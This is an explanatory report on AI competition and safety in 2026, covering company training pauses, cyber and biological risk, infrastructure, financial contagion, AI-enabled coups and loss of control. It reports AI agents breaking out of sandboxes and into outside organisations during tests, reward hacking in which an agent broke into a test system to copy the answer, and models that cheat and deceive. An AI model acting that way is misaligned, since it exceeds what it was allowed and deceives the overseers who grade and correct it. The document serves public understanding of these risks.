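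The accusations became more pointed when Anthropic sold shares to the public. On 18 November, the day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the MisAnthropic Statement. At least 80 researchers, executives and academics had signed it, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). They said that Anthropic warns of self-improving AI "yet races to build it first", and that it had weakened its own safety pledges. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* lists two Nobel laureates and a co-founder of xAI, one of Anthropic's rivals, among the signatories. Some signatories want AI to advance faster, and others want it to slow down. Exame notes that the statement accuses the company over its conduct and contains no test of its models.

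Anthropic's prospectus, which describes its business to investors, supports part of the charge. Mint reports that Anthropic presented Claude's help in building the next Claude as a "virtuous cycle" and a possible competitive advantage. The newsletter writer Zvi goes further in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. He reads the prospectus as placing recursive self-improvement at the core of the business plan, with Anthropic telling investors that it will lose to its rivals without it.

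If that reading is right, competition is a documented reason for developing what Anthropic says could escape human control. A prospectus is stronger evidence than a blog post because a company can be sued for misleading investors. But fear of lawsuits also leads companies to list as many risks as they can, including losing to a competitor. Even if competition gives companies a reason to hurry, that isn't evidence that they have cut safety work.

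The share sale raised $81.3 billion, the most on record, and briefly valued Anthropic at about $2 trillion. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, Amodei promised that day that the company would not "bend to either business or political pressure", implying that competition would not set its pace in future. The money makes the promise easier to keep, since Anthropic can wait without running out of cash. But Anthropic now also has shareholders who expect rapid growth.

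The most likely cases of neglected safety work are the security tests that went wrong. Besides OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, models from Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into outside organisations during such tests in 2026. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Google's Gemini got into three companies in May, and Google disclosed this in September after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal. Meta blamed a misconfiguration that had given its model access to the internet. Similar mistakes by four competitors within months suggest an industry moving too quickly to check its work. But the tests may have been new and the models better at hacking than anyone had expected, so here too the role of competition is an inference.

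### Who has slowed down?

Both leading companies held back work during the second half of 2026, as the following table shows.

| Announced | Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI | Parts of its work on GPT-6 Astra | Astra reached its first customers on 3 September |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks, with its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August |
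| 31 August | Anthropic | Its riskier training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise | Several weeks |
| By 25 September | OpenAI | Other training and tool use by its most capable models | Until it was confident in additional safeguards |
| 28 September | OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |

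Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that the Astra delay may have been the first time a frontier company publicly slowed a model because of what it could do in a cyberattack. OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached "critical", the highest danger level in its own rules. Anthropic, despite its reputation for greater caution, said that month that its most capable models needed no pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

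These decisions are evidence against the idea that competition makes restraint impossible. OpenAI stopped work while a close rival continued and both companies were trying to attract investors. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that when OpenAI released Astra, it limited the strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers.

But the August and September pauses were short, or ended in a release within weeks, and most came after something had gone wrong. The Press Trust of India reported that the late September pause followed an agent in training getting past OpenAI's internet restrictions. The Associated Press linked the same pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. A company that improves its safeguards after an accident may be showing restraint, or it may be doing work it should have finished before, which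 would suggest that it had rushed earlier.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers were concerned about unauthorised behaviour, then released its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, less than eight weeks later. Rivals were close. By Zvi's account, GPT-6.2 was three points behind Anthropic's newest model on a widely used index of capability and one ahead of Google's. He found it clever but a step back in many kinds of usefulness. None of this establishes whether OpenAI solved the problem or lowered its standard. Repeating on GPT-6.2 the tests that GPT-6.1 failed, and publishing both sets of results, would show which it did.

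### Amodei's two essays

On 12 September Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). AI had begun to speed up the development of AI, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a more capable swarm of disobedient agents might do. He worried that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would pass the $100 billion threshold for a national catastrophe.

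He did not ask for a halt. By "pacing" he meant that companies should take enough time to make their models safe and let outsiders confirm it. The plan has three steps:

1. Each company gives independent evaluators ongoing access, much like that of an employee.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes cooperation difficult.
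3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China.

Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models of the time were too weak to reveal the problems that matter, whereas current models cheat and deceive well enough for researchers to study. He argues that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the chance that something goes seriously wrong. If he is right, full-speed development leaves valuable safety work undone. He also accepts that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but he does not say it has caused Anthropic to cut corners.

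Amodei (2026) published the second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, on 30 November, eleven days after the share sale. The essay outlines a law with compulsory risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, limits on the speed of recursive self-improvement, and limits on progress that gets ahead of safety. He still considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because an authoritarian state might build advanced AI first.

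Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted this and that the company wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. He promised a longer delay if progress was unsatisfactory, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and had fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Unlike the other accounts, Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* states that Anthropic had also paused general releases of new advanced models, although the article notes that the company had kept releasing models in recent months.

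Six weeks is a serious delay by the industry's standards. Amodei says that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China's. Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and between an eighth and a quarter of a six-to-twelve-month lead over China.

Anthropic's delay in pretraining looks smaller given how fast the company is moving. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, as WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports. A company that stopped all work for six weeks and worked at double speed for the other 46 weeks of the year would still make as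 much progress as it would have made in 92 weeks at the old rate. Anthropic's delay applies only to pretraining, so its other research can continue.

Even so, the delay is the best evidence in 2026 of a company making a sacrifice for caution without an accident forcing it to. It also goes further than the prospectus suggested. According to Zvi, Anthropic told investors in that document that it would accept embedded evaluators even if no other company did, but would slow down only if the whole industry did.

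Anthropic appears willing to do more if its rivals have to do the same. Scripps News reports that it will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future models. The law that Amodei proposes might require 60 to 90 days, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. The company is volunteering less than a quarter of the delay it would accept if a rule bound everyone. Competition probably explains at least part of the difference, though Amodei may also want to see how the shorter wait works before asking for more.

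Embedded evaluators could narrow that difference by showing each company whether its rivals are holding back too. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said he agreed with Amodei about pacing and promised to admit evaluators too, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Anthropic and OpenAI have since let some in. But Zvi reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither gives them the full employee-like access Amodei described, because both have commercial secrets to protect. If he is right, competition is limiting a safety measure both companies support.

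### Governments on the pace of AI

The US government says openly that competition is its reason for not slowing down. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, according to Axios, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal on the ground that "whoever wins AI wins". Trump has also called appeals for a slowdown a "hoax". These statements are better evidence of motive than anything available about the companies. But declining to require safety work is different from cutting it, because companies can still do it themselves.

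The National reports that the White House also demanded that Anthropic remove some limits on military use of its models, and that the two were still fighting over this in court in November. Because these limits govern how the models are used, removing them would not necessarily mean less testing. Any link between the demand and rivalry with China would have to be inferred.

Trump has nevertheless accepted some oversight. On 29 September he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls and an outside auditor. The accord is voluntary, so a company that falls behind can abandon it without penalty. A few days earlier, the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold regular talks. These measures could eventually help each side judge whether the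 other is rushing, but they do not limit how fast either may develop AI.

Beijing responded coldly to Amodei's plan. Alberto quotes Chinese criticism of it as a "Cold War playbook", and the state-run Global Times called it an attempt to preserve American dominance. That complaint has some basis. Amodei wants tighter controls on the advanced chips that China can buy, and it is difficult to ask China for trust while trying to keep it behind.

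Other politicians want to go much further. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on AI too powerful for people to control. According to Business Standard, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments on 23 November to agree within a year on a common framework for managing AI risks. Neither proposal had become binding by early December.

### Do calls to slow down serve the leading firms?

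Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but doubts that Amodei should set the pace. Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed slowing it. A company in the lead gains from any rule that keeps everyone roughly where they are, and a firm with billions of dollars can meet strict requirements more easily than a newcomer can.

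The companies' lobbying gives critics stronger evidence. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) describes the two rivals as united against models that anyone can download and modify. Such models compete with their products, but are also harder to withdraw if they prove dangerous. In Massachusetts, Anthropic supported a bill that required independent testing every six months, while OpenAI endorsed a weaker one. The Center for AI Safety accuses Anthropic of trying to weaken laws in California and New York. If that is true, it counts against the company's sincerity, but it also weakens the claim that the company lobbies to shut out smaller competitors, since they would benefit from weaker laws too.

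Anthropic can reply that the rules it proposes would fall on companies like itself. They would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. A firm that only wanted protection from newcomers would be unlikely to propose rules that exempt them. Amodei also wants states to be able to pass stricter laws and opposes weakening companies' liability for harm.

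This answers the complaint about newcomers better than the complaint about large rivals, because a limit on progress would bind the big companies most likely to overtake Anthropic. It is not clear that Anthropic was ahead. Zvi describes the third quarter of 2026 as a rough patch in which it struggled against OpenAI, and GPT-6 Astra had gone on sale nine days before Amodei's first essay. A company that was behind would also have a selfish reason to want its rival to wait, so critics could question Amodei's motives whether Anthropic was ahead or behind.

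Amodei's motives also have little bearing on whether the danger is real. They matter more in deciding who should write and enforce the rules, and on that he has partly conceded Karpf's point. He says nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

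## How could AI cause harm on a national scale within a few years?

A company that cuts its safety work harms a country only if something then goes badly wrong outside the company. The harm could come from cyberattacks on essential services, biological weapons, faults in AI systems that run infrastructure, financial contagion, or the use of AI to seize or erode constitutional power. Several of these could be caused either by an AI system acting against its operators or by people whose AI does what they ask.

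### How a local failure becomes a national one

On 19 July 2024 the security firm CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The update disrupted airlines, hospitals and emergency call centres in many countries at once because they all used the same product. CrowdStrike withdrew it within 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many machines by hand, and Delta Air Lines took about five days to recover. Parametrix, an insurance firm, put the direct losses of America's 500 largest companies at $5.4 billion, about a twentieth of the $100 billion threshold for a national catastrophe.

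A fault in a popular AI model could affect many organizations at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 power companies each have a 1% chance of a serious AI failure in a given year. If they use unrelated systems, the chance that ten or more fail in the same year is less than one in ten million. If they all use one model and its fault hits everyone at once, there is a 1% chance that all 100 fail together. Both cases average one failure a year, but sharing a model makes a widespread failure far more likely.

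Simultaneous failures also take longer to repair. If the country has five repair crews and each needs a week per company, 100 failures spread over many years cause 100 company-weeks of lost service. If all 100 happen on one day, the last companies are out of service for 20 weeks and the total is 1,050 company-weeks.

Tight links between systems also make the harm worse, because a power cut soon stops water pumps and phone masts. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, applies the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents" to AI. Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts affect one another faster than people can respond. AI agents add complexity and act quickly, so Jackson expects AI accidents to become normal.

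But Jackson does not expect them to be national catastrophes. He and a colleague had earlier outlined plausible AI incidents costing from millions of dollars to billions or more, all of which he places well below that level. They based these on past cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters, a method that could miss a new kind of event. Still, anyone who predicts a larger incident has to explain what would make it larger.

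### Cyberattacks on essential services

An attacker who wants to cause a national catastrophe has to break into a network, reach the computers that run something essential, stop them, and keep enough of them stopped for long enough that people die or the losses become enormous.

AI has become very good at breaking into computer networks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests frontier models on simulated company networks called cyber ranges. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended range. AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Models start without a password and have to take over a fictional company's research systems. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports the results of testing both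 models with their cyber safeguards switched off.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Every completed run | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The widely reported time of about five hours was GPT-6.2's fastest run. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

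The cost may matter more than the time. At $168 a run, a criminal could attack a thousand networks for $168,000 without recruiting a thousand skilled hackers.

The simulated network differed from real ones. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that no security team was watching and that AISI had turned off one of Windows' main protections because it did not work well in the simulation. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. But AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), and a bigger budget or a human partner might have improved them. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of Britain's National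 Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the test did not show that a model could evade a capable security team, but also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation the security firm carried out with OpenAI, also reports a sharp improvement, with Astra solving 86 of 226 difficult challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solving 34. On 1 September OpenAI rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, the first time it had given a model that rating. Under OpenAI's 2025 safety framework, the rating applies only to a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. The rating is OpenAI's own judgement of what Astra can do, and is only weak evidence of how much damage anyone will do with it.

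The evidence is much weaker for the later steps. In April, Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, a test range that simulates industrial equipment, though AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily show the model was bad at such attacks. Tech Jack Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks* repeats a claim that a Mythos model had succeeded in about three of ten attempts by May, but the company had not confirmed the figure.

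Even attackers who reach industrial controls may not do much damage. In December 2015, hackers whom Western governments link to Russia cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers. Engineers restored it by hand within six hours. By comparison, the Texas winter storm of February 2021 left more than 4.5 million homes and businesses without electricity, some of them for days. The state counted 246 deaths, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated losses of $80 billion to $130 billion. An attacker would have to cause a blackout roughly as severe as the one in Texas to pass the $100 billion threshold, and probably a worse one to pass 1,000 deaths.

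The AI-assisted attacks known so far are much smaller. The Jakarta Post lists recent attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays pensions and benefits, lost some online services for days after an AI-powered hack, according to Engadget. These attacks are evidence that criminals or spies now use AI against governments, but they don't show how much worse AI made the attacks.

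Defenders mostly need to use measures they already know. Haigh advises them to take unnecessary systems off the internet, fix flaws within hours, remove equipment they cannot patch, and practise restoring essential services from backups. AI can help find the flaws, but CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* argues that AI won't automatically favour defenders. A hospital still needs staff to install the fix, and often needs permission to switch off a machine that patients are using.

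Rushing AI development would increase the risk from hacking mainly by leaving less time to fix security flaws. Advanced hacking capabilities would probably arrive at any pace of development. In June the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that these capabilities would become broadly available within the year, whatever AI companies did to restrict them. CyberScoop noted that the agencies cited no specific secret evidence.

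Their prediction fits AISI's 2025 evaluations, in which models that anyone can download trailed the best commercial models by six to ten months on cyber tasks. The gap has since narrowed, though AISI does not assume that downloadable models will match the latest advances as quickly. A company that restricts its best model therefore gives defenders some months at most. Six months is long enough to patch a web server, but replacing a power station's control equipment can take years.

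### The warning about encryption

Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. Much of the internet relies on RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, whose security depends on mathematical problems too hard for today's computers. A large enough quantum computer could solve them, so governments and companies have been moving to "post-quantum" methods designed to withstand quantum attacks.

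In a joint statement on 2 December 2026, the NSA (America's codebreaking agency), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the White House's cyber office said that American AI companies had disclosed "discoveries that impact the security of some cryptography currently in use". After consulting the companies, they judged that recent AI advances did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography. They did not name any algorithm, describe any method or say when the threat might become immediate.

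The NSA sounded more alarmed in a separate notice to operators of sensitive government systems. It called the discoveries, combined with quantum computing, a "significant threat", according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. The two documents are consistent because spies can store encrypted messages now and read them once a method of breaking the encryption becomes practical, so even a distant threat endangers information that must stay secret for a long time.

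Many people confused this warning with research that Anthropic had published days earlier. Its unreleased Claude models had found a theoretically faster way for quantum computers to attack mathematical problems behind two of the new post-quantum standards. But according to ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026), the method only helps with keys far larger than anyone uses, and Anthropic said it had no practical consequences for today's security. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) explains that the government was warning about something else, which the companies had disclosed privately.

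Outsiders can only guess what that is. Soghoian reports that Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, suspects there is an attack on common elliptic curves that works on ordinary computers. Valsorda inferred this from which algorithms the NSA flagged. The security writer Bruce Schneier says a reliable source told him that one such curve, P-256, was "broken", but warns that cryptographers use that word differently than other people do.

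The best publicly known attack on the elliptic curve P-256 by ordinary computers takes roughly 2¹²⁸ steps. Cryptographers would call the curve broken if someone found an attack that took 2¹⁰⁰, because it would be about 270 million times faster. But a machine performing a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years to complete it. Experts consulted for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

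A practical attack could cause national harm. Someone able to forge the digital signatures that protect software could send malicious updates to millions of computers, much as CrowdStrike accidentally sent a faulty one. But the public evidence does not show that a practical attack exists, or that anyone hostile has the undisclosed findings.

Defenders can upgrade to post-quantum encryption, although doing so too quickly is risky. The United States and Britain aim to finish the upgrade by the start of 2031. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, has moved its deadline from 2029 to 2027, according to WSVN's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems*. About 70% of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection, but that figure overstates progress because a few big platforms carry so much of the traffic. Segal (2026), in *What the NSA's Post-Quantum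 Encryption Warning Really Means*, expects small firms that keep critical data on their own networks to struggle. Soghoian fears that panicked organisations will take important systems down while upgrading them.

The AI companies seem to have behaved carefully here, since they told the government before publishing. But if AI progress has brought the danger forward by several years, organisations that planned to finish in 2031 have lost time they were counting on, whether or not any developer skipped a test.

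### Biological weapons

A contagious disease can spread from one city to a whole country without a shared computer system. Covid-19 killed more than 1.1 million Americans. To cause a similar pandemic deliberately, a person or group would have to choose a pathogen, obtain or make it, produce enough of it and release it without being stopped.

AI models can provide a great deal of biological information, but making a pathogen also takes practical skill. Hong and colleagues tested whether AI supplies that skill in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026. They randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory tasks with either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. The tasks stood in for the main steps of making a virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%).

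With so few successes, the trial could not have detected a moderate effect on completing the whole sequence. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made the novices about 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have slightly reduced their chance of success or more than doubled it.

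The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent virologists. It is much weaker evidence about later models or about people who already have training. The researchers ran it between June and August 2025, and by the time they published, AI companies had released newer models. No comparable trial of 2026 models appears to be public. If companies keep releasing models at this pace, people will nearly always have stopped using the tested model by the time a careful laboratory trial is published.

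The system card, or safety report, that Anthropic published with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 gives more reason to worry about skilled users. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. Outsiders cannot fully check either judgement, but a company has little commercial reason to exaggerate how much its product would help a terrorist.

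This is consistent with the trial, which concerned different people. A well-resourced group already has laboratories and trained staff, but it may lack good advice. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed at least 13 people in a nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995. It had money and scientists in the early 1990s, yet investigators found no deaths from its attempts to spread disease. A patient expert adviser might have helped it find its mistakes in those attempts.

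Practical laboratory work therefore remains the biggest obstacle for novices. Capable groups are held back more by unwillingness, since few want to start an epidemic, and a government that did would have to expect the disease to reach its own people.

Companies that make DNA to order can check what customers are buying, and AI developers can block dangerous requests. Governments can monitor sewage for new diseases, stockpile good masks and prepare to make vaccines quickly. Most of these measures would also help in a natural pandemic, so they are worth paying for even if the danger from AI turns out to be small.

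Haste could do more lasting damage in biology than in cybersecurity. A developer that releases a downloadable model before testing its biological capabilities cannot recall the model afterwards. Software makers can sometimes fix a flaw within hours, but in 2020 protecting a population against a new disease took most of a year, even with an exceptionally fast vaccine programme.

### Faults in systems that run infrastructure, transport or defence

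An AI system can also cause harm without an attacker. An operator gives it control over something important, conditions change in a way nobody tested, and it makes the same bad decision in many places before anyone can intervene.

On 14 August 2003 the alarm software at an Ohio electricity company failed without warning, and its operators did not realise that they were losing power lines. The outages spread until about 50 million people in the United States and Canada had no electricity. Official estimates of the American cost ranged from $4 billion to $10 billion. Most people had power again within two days, which limited the damage.

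The harm from a deadly update to self-driving cars, an example given by Michael Wooldridge, would depend heavily on how many cars received it. Suppose a faulty update causes one death for every 10,000 cars that receive it. It would probably kill nobody if sent to a city fleet of 3,000 robotaxis, but it would kill 1,000 people if sent to 10 million privately owned cars, enough for a national catastrophe. If the manufacturer first sent the update to 1% of those cars and waited, about ten people would die before it could stop the rollout. No such fault has occurred on anything like this scale.

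Military mistakes could be far deadlier. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided it was a false alarm because a real attack would have involved many more missiles. An automated system might have treated the same data as an attack. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement matters, but a person with two minutes to approve an AI system's recommendation may not have much control.

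For most infrastructure, the main uncertainty is how much control people will give AI by 2030. Power stations and railways have physical safety devices that work without AI, and their operators tend to change things slowly. Offices are adopting AI faster. Jackson cites a 2026 Deloitte survey of companies already using AI, in which almost a quarter reported at least moderate use of AI agents, but only one in five said they had a mature way of governing them.

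Operators can limit the damage by introducing updates in stages, keeping manual controls, training people to use them, and not relying on one model for everything. The NSA and its partners published principles for putting AI into industrial systems in December 2025, and in October 2026 the NSA and others added advice on preparing for AI-related incidents. These are recommendations, and a company under pressure to cut staff may want to remove manual backups to save money.

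Rushed adoption of AI matters at least as much as rushed development. An electricity company that replaces its control-room staff too early can cause an accident even if the developer tested the model thoroughly. Jackson thinks competition could eventually reward care, because a firm or country that adopts AI later but has fewer accidents may overtake the early leaders. That incentive is weaker for a firm that risks causing a blackout, because a blackout mostly hurts people outside the firm.

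### Financial contagion

Shares in American companies are worth well over $50 trillion, so a 1% fall is a paper loss of more than $500 billion. Markets often fall that much in a day without any catastrophe. For this route, the $100 billion threshold makes sense only if it counts lasting damage, such as lost output and bailouts, and excludes changes in share prices.

Automated trading could cause a crash if many firms used similar AI models and all sold in response to the same signal. Falling prices would prompt more selling, and investors who had borrowed heavily would have to sell too. The Financial Stability Board, which advises the world's largest economies, warned in 2024 that AI could make markets move together and leave banks dependent on a few suppliers. The warning included no measurements of how similar trading firms' AI models had become.

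Programs simpler than advanced AI have already caused sudden financial losses. On 6 May 2010, automated selling helped push the Dow Jones index down by almost 1,000 points within minutes, though the index recovered most of the loss that afternoon. In August 2012, faulty software cost the trading firm Knight Capital about $440 million in 45 minutes and nearly destroyed the company. Neither event set off a wider crisis. American exchanges now halt all trading when the market falls by 7%, which gives people time to find out what has happened.

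It is doubtful that a sudden market crash would damage the economy unless banks and other lenders were already fragile. Regulators can reduce that fragility by limiting borrowing and testing whether banks could survive a sharp fall. They can also ask which AI suppliers the banks share.

A collapse in AI investment seems more likely to cause harm on a national scale. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $400 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, much of it for AI. If investors decided AI would earn much less than hoped, share prices would fall, construction would stop and some lenders would lose money. The Bank of England warned in October 2025 that the risk of a sharp market correction had grown, and pointed to the high valuations of AI companies.

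Two past crashes suggest how bad a crash in AI investment could be. After the dot-com boom ended in 2000, the Nasdaq index eventually fell 78%, but the American recession that followed was mild. The collapse in house prices before 2008 did far more damage because households and banks had borrowed so much against property. The more data centres rely on borrowed money, and the harder it is to see who lent it, the more an AI crash would resemble the housing crash.

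Such a bust could pass the $100 billion threshold without any AI system doing anything dangerous, and might happen because AI had fallen short of expectations. The race would be partly responsible, since companies that fear falling behind have a reason to build too much. But building too much is different from skipping safety work, so the bust would not support the warnings of people like Jacob Coxon. A sudden compulsory pause might even start the crash by cutting the profits that investors expect, so governments that want to slow AI down would be wise to check first whether banks could withstand a crash.

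### Seizing or eroding constitutional power

A leader who wants to ignore the constitution normally needs many people to cooperate. On 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the parliament. Some of the soldiers were visibly reluctant to use force, and lawmakers got inside and voted to end martial law within hours. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April.

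AI could weaken this protection by replacing people who might refuse orders. In 1989 East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 employees and 189,000 informers, together roughly one for every 60 citizens. AI can already transcribe calls, recognise faces and search messages with far fewer staff. A government could use it to identify opponents, then threaten their jobs or prosecute them selectively. If AI eventually ran police drones or military units as well, fewer officers could disobey.

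Empirical evidence supports the surveillance part. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao, Yang and colleagues studied Chinese government purchases of facial-recognition technology. Local authorities bought more of it after unrest, and larger purchases were followed by less unrest. The study supports the view that AI helps an authoritarian government keep control. It is much weaker evidence that AI could help someone take control of a democracy, because China was already authoritarian.

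*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, describes three scenarios in which a person or small group uses AI to seize power. A head of government could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only one person. Someone inside a company could build a hidden loyalty into a model that the army later adopts. A small group might keep the most capable systems for itself and use them to outplan everyone else. No one has yet carried out such a coup.

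In an established democracy, the hardest part of seizing power is still gaining control of the armed forces and overcoming the courts, which today's AI cannot do for anyone. Gradual erosion of civil liberties faces no comparable obstacle. Each new database or camera network may have a reasonable purpose, and a country can lose much of its freedom without an event that opponents recognise as a coup.

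Legislators can require warrants for AI surveillance, as they do for phone taps, and make a named official accountable for every use of force. Courts and parliaments need their own experts and AI systems so that the executive is not the only branch able to use the technology. Developers can train models to refuse plainly illegal orders and let outsiders check the models for hidden loyalties. Such refusals are useful only if governments cannot demand their removal. The White House's fight with Anthropic over limits on military use shows that a company can resist, but also how much pressure it may face.

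The danger that someone will use AI to seize power would probably arise even if every developer completed its safety work, because an obedient and reliable AI system would be useful to an aspiring autocrat. Haste makes this danger harder to prevent. A rushed inspection is more likely to miss an AI system's hidden loyalties, and a government that believes it is racing China can use the race to justify giving its security services new AI tools before anyone has written the rules.

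## Could developers lose control of their own systems?

Anyone who hopes to seize power with AI needs it to obey, but even developers can't yet rely on their own models to do so, partly because of how they train them.

### How training can reward the wrong thing

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program called a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. The grader rewards what it can measure, which may not be what the developer wanted. If a shortcut scores as well as honest work, the model learns the shortcut, which researchers call reward hacking.

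Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model can solve a hard task honestly 20% of the time and find a way to cheat 60% of the time. If the grader catches half of the cheating, cheating still succeeds 30% of the time, more often than honest work. Honest work scores better only if the grader catches more than two-thirds of the cheating. On an impossible task, honest work never scores, so cheating scores better unless the grader catches all of it. Developers can reduce the incentive to cheat by scoring a detected cheat below an honest admission of failure, but they still have to detect enough of the cheating.

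OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an old, harmless case in which an agent playing a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. OpenAI found a more serious case while training a recent model. An agent asked to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original broke into the part of the test system that held the original, copied it and received a high score, so training reinforced the break-in.

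The same kind of mistake by a developer can do far more harm when an agent can find unknown security flaws. The boat could act only inside its game, but such an agent can reach other people's computers in pursuit of a score.

Greater ability should also help a model work out what people want. Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* argues that goals in human language are always underspecified, and that the model behind the Hugging Face attack chose the easier path because it didn't understand the difference. But misunderstanding explains that attack poorly, because the agents were told to use one specific flaw in one program, and many of them noted in writing that attacking another company was outside their task but did it anyway.

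### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well an AI system can attack software. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' maximum capabilities. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that was supposed to have no internet access.

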